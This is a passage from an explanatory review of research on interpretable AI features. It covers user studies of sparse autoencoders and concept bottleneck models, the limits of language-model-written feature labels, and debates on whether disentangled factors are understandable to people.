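There is less evidence for language models. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, asked five PhD students, all familiar with sparse autoencoders, to explore 6,144 features of a news classifier for 30 minutes. The students liked the tool but found some features they couldn't interpret or couldn't reactivate with their own texts. Part of the problem was the display, which showed only a few words around each activation. The pilot had no comparison group.

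### Using concepts to make decisions

The largest experiments on concept bottleneck models measure whether people make better decisions with a model's help. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) asked 363 people to spot fraudulent emails and 342 others to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. It used six concepts per task, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

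| Help from the model | Emails: correct (%) | Sparrows: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Its answer | 81 | 79 |
| Its answer and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Its answer and concepts that people can change | 83 | 83 |

Overall, neither version with concepts was significantly better than the answer alone in either task. But on emails that the model had misjudged, people who saw its concepts got 68% right, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer.

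About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Among those who did, accuracy on sparrows was 86%, compared with 79% for the answer alone, a difference that was barely statistically significant. However, these people may simply have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are most likely to help when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to see, and people actively work with them.

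Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, had found similar results with smaller groups. In a study of 104 people playing Blackjack, seeing the model's concepts raised accuracy from 85% to 91% with an accurate model and from 78% to 81% with a less accurate one. Changing the concepts did not significantly improve accuracy further. Among 12 people with expertise in dermatology, accuracy was 79% for those who changed concepts and 78% for those who didn't. People's changes often made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's answer, which suggests that the model weighted the concepts differently than people did, and that a person can understand every concept without understanding how the model combines them.

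Neither team compared mixed concepts with clean ones. A screen that shows each concept only as present or absent also hides any leakage in its exact value. There is therefore little human evidence on mixing itself. Among these studies, only Ross and colleagues' compares people's performance on encodings with known disentanglement scores, and those encodings had just five units. Some newer studies mainly collect opinions. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026), for instance, asked three groups of 21 to 23 people which explanations they preferred, which concepts seemed relevant, and how well descriptions fitted pictures.

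### Labels written by language models

People can't examine every feature when there are thousands, so researchers often ask language models to do it. The usual procedure, which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2023, works roughly as follows:

1. Show a language model several inputs that strongly activate a feature, along with the feature's value at each point, and ask what they have in common.
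2. Give the resulting label to a language model along with new inputs, some that strongly activate the feature and some chosen at random. Ask it to predict the feature's values.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual values. This is the label's score.

An early blog post, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, used this method on two layers of the small language model Pythia-70M. Features similar to those of sparse autoencoders scored higher than every alternative the post tested.

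A feature that mixes concepts can still get a high score. Suppose a feature has the value 10 for academic citations and 4 for Korean text, and that each makes up 1% of all texts. Half of the texts that activate the feature are Korean, but the strongest examples are all citations, so the label will be "citations". If the test uses five strong examples and five random texts, there is a 95% chance that none of the random texts is Korean, and the label can then get a perfect score of 1. Even if one random text is Korean, the score is about 0.97. A label can also get a high score by listing everything a mixed feature responds to, such as "cat faces and the fronts of cars".

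A low score is just as hard to interpret, because the language model may be at fault rather than the feature. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to pictures in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* by dividing each picture into 16 squares and having a model describe every square. Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and data set. Shuffling the descriptions lowered the score from 0.35 to about zero in the case they checked, so the scores do depend on what the pictures show. But any detail missing from the descriptions also lowers the score.

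The label score did not correlate strongly with the picture-similarity score that the 71 people had judged. For one network, the classic sparse autoencoder scored higher on picture similarity, but another type had better labels. The choice of score can therefore determine which autoencoder looks more interpretable.

Chiaburu and colleagues checked their method with 16 people, who labelled two features and predicted their values. The features responded to branches and to water, and most people recognised both. People's average scores were 0.51 and 0.63, lower than the language model's 0.66 and 0.88. Across 14 pictures, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The team takes this as evidence that the method reflects human judgement, but two easily named features are weak evidence about the thousands of others.

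These labels describe only what activates a feature. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) points out that testing descriptions of a neuron's effect on the output will require different methods.

### When the right factors are unfamiliar

Whitney also has a more realistic example of how disentanglement can make an encoding harder to understand: the stock market. The best and most independent factor for predicting prices might combine public opinion in the news, consumer confidence and the estimated chance that the US central bank will raise interest rates. Suppose this factor is

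0.5 × opinion + 0.3 × confidence − 0.2 × chance of a rate rise

If one of the true factors behind a market is a combination of news, confidence and the chance of a rate rise, a unit that copies that combination is disentangled, but an analyst would find it mixed. When confidence is 0, a value of 0 in the unit could mean neutral news and no chance of a rate rise, or good news (0.4) and a certain rise. Whitney thinks three separate units would be easier to interpret, even if the combination describes the market better. He expects less conflict between disentanglement and interpretability in areas such as vision, where people are good at working out what produced the things they see.

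Colin and colleagues suggest that the conflict may occur in vision too. One explanation they give for the foundation models' low scores is that these models have developed "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. There are two simpler explanations. The networks that scored higher had learned from category names that people chose, which may have made their features more like human concepts. The foundation models' features also tended to fire over larger areas, which makes it harder for people to tell what a feature detects. Across the six networks, features that fired in small areas were easier to understand.

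The main reply to the objection is that people, especially experts, can learn new concepts. A doctor understands "intraepithelial" because she has studied medicine, and Whitney himself describes science as a search for the most disentangled description of the world. The slider study gives this some support. Participants improved most consistently with the true factors and with the digit model trained on labels. One student could tell what certain sliders did without having a word for it, so people may use a feature before they can name it. But the tasks took only minutes, and most of the sliders people understood controlled familiar properties such as size or line thickness.

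Learning a new concept also takes effort. Sparse autoencoders often learn different features from run to run, so an expert could spend weeks learning a feature that the next run doesn't contain. None of these studies taught people an unfamiliar feature and later tested whether they could use it.
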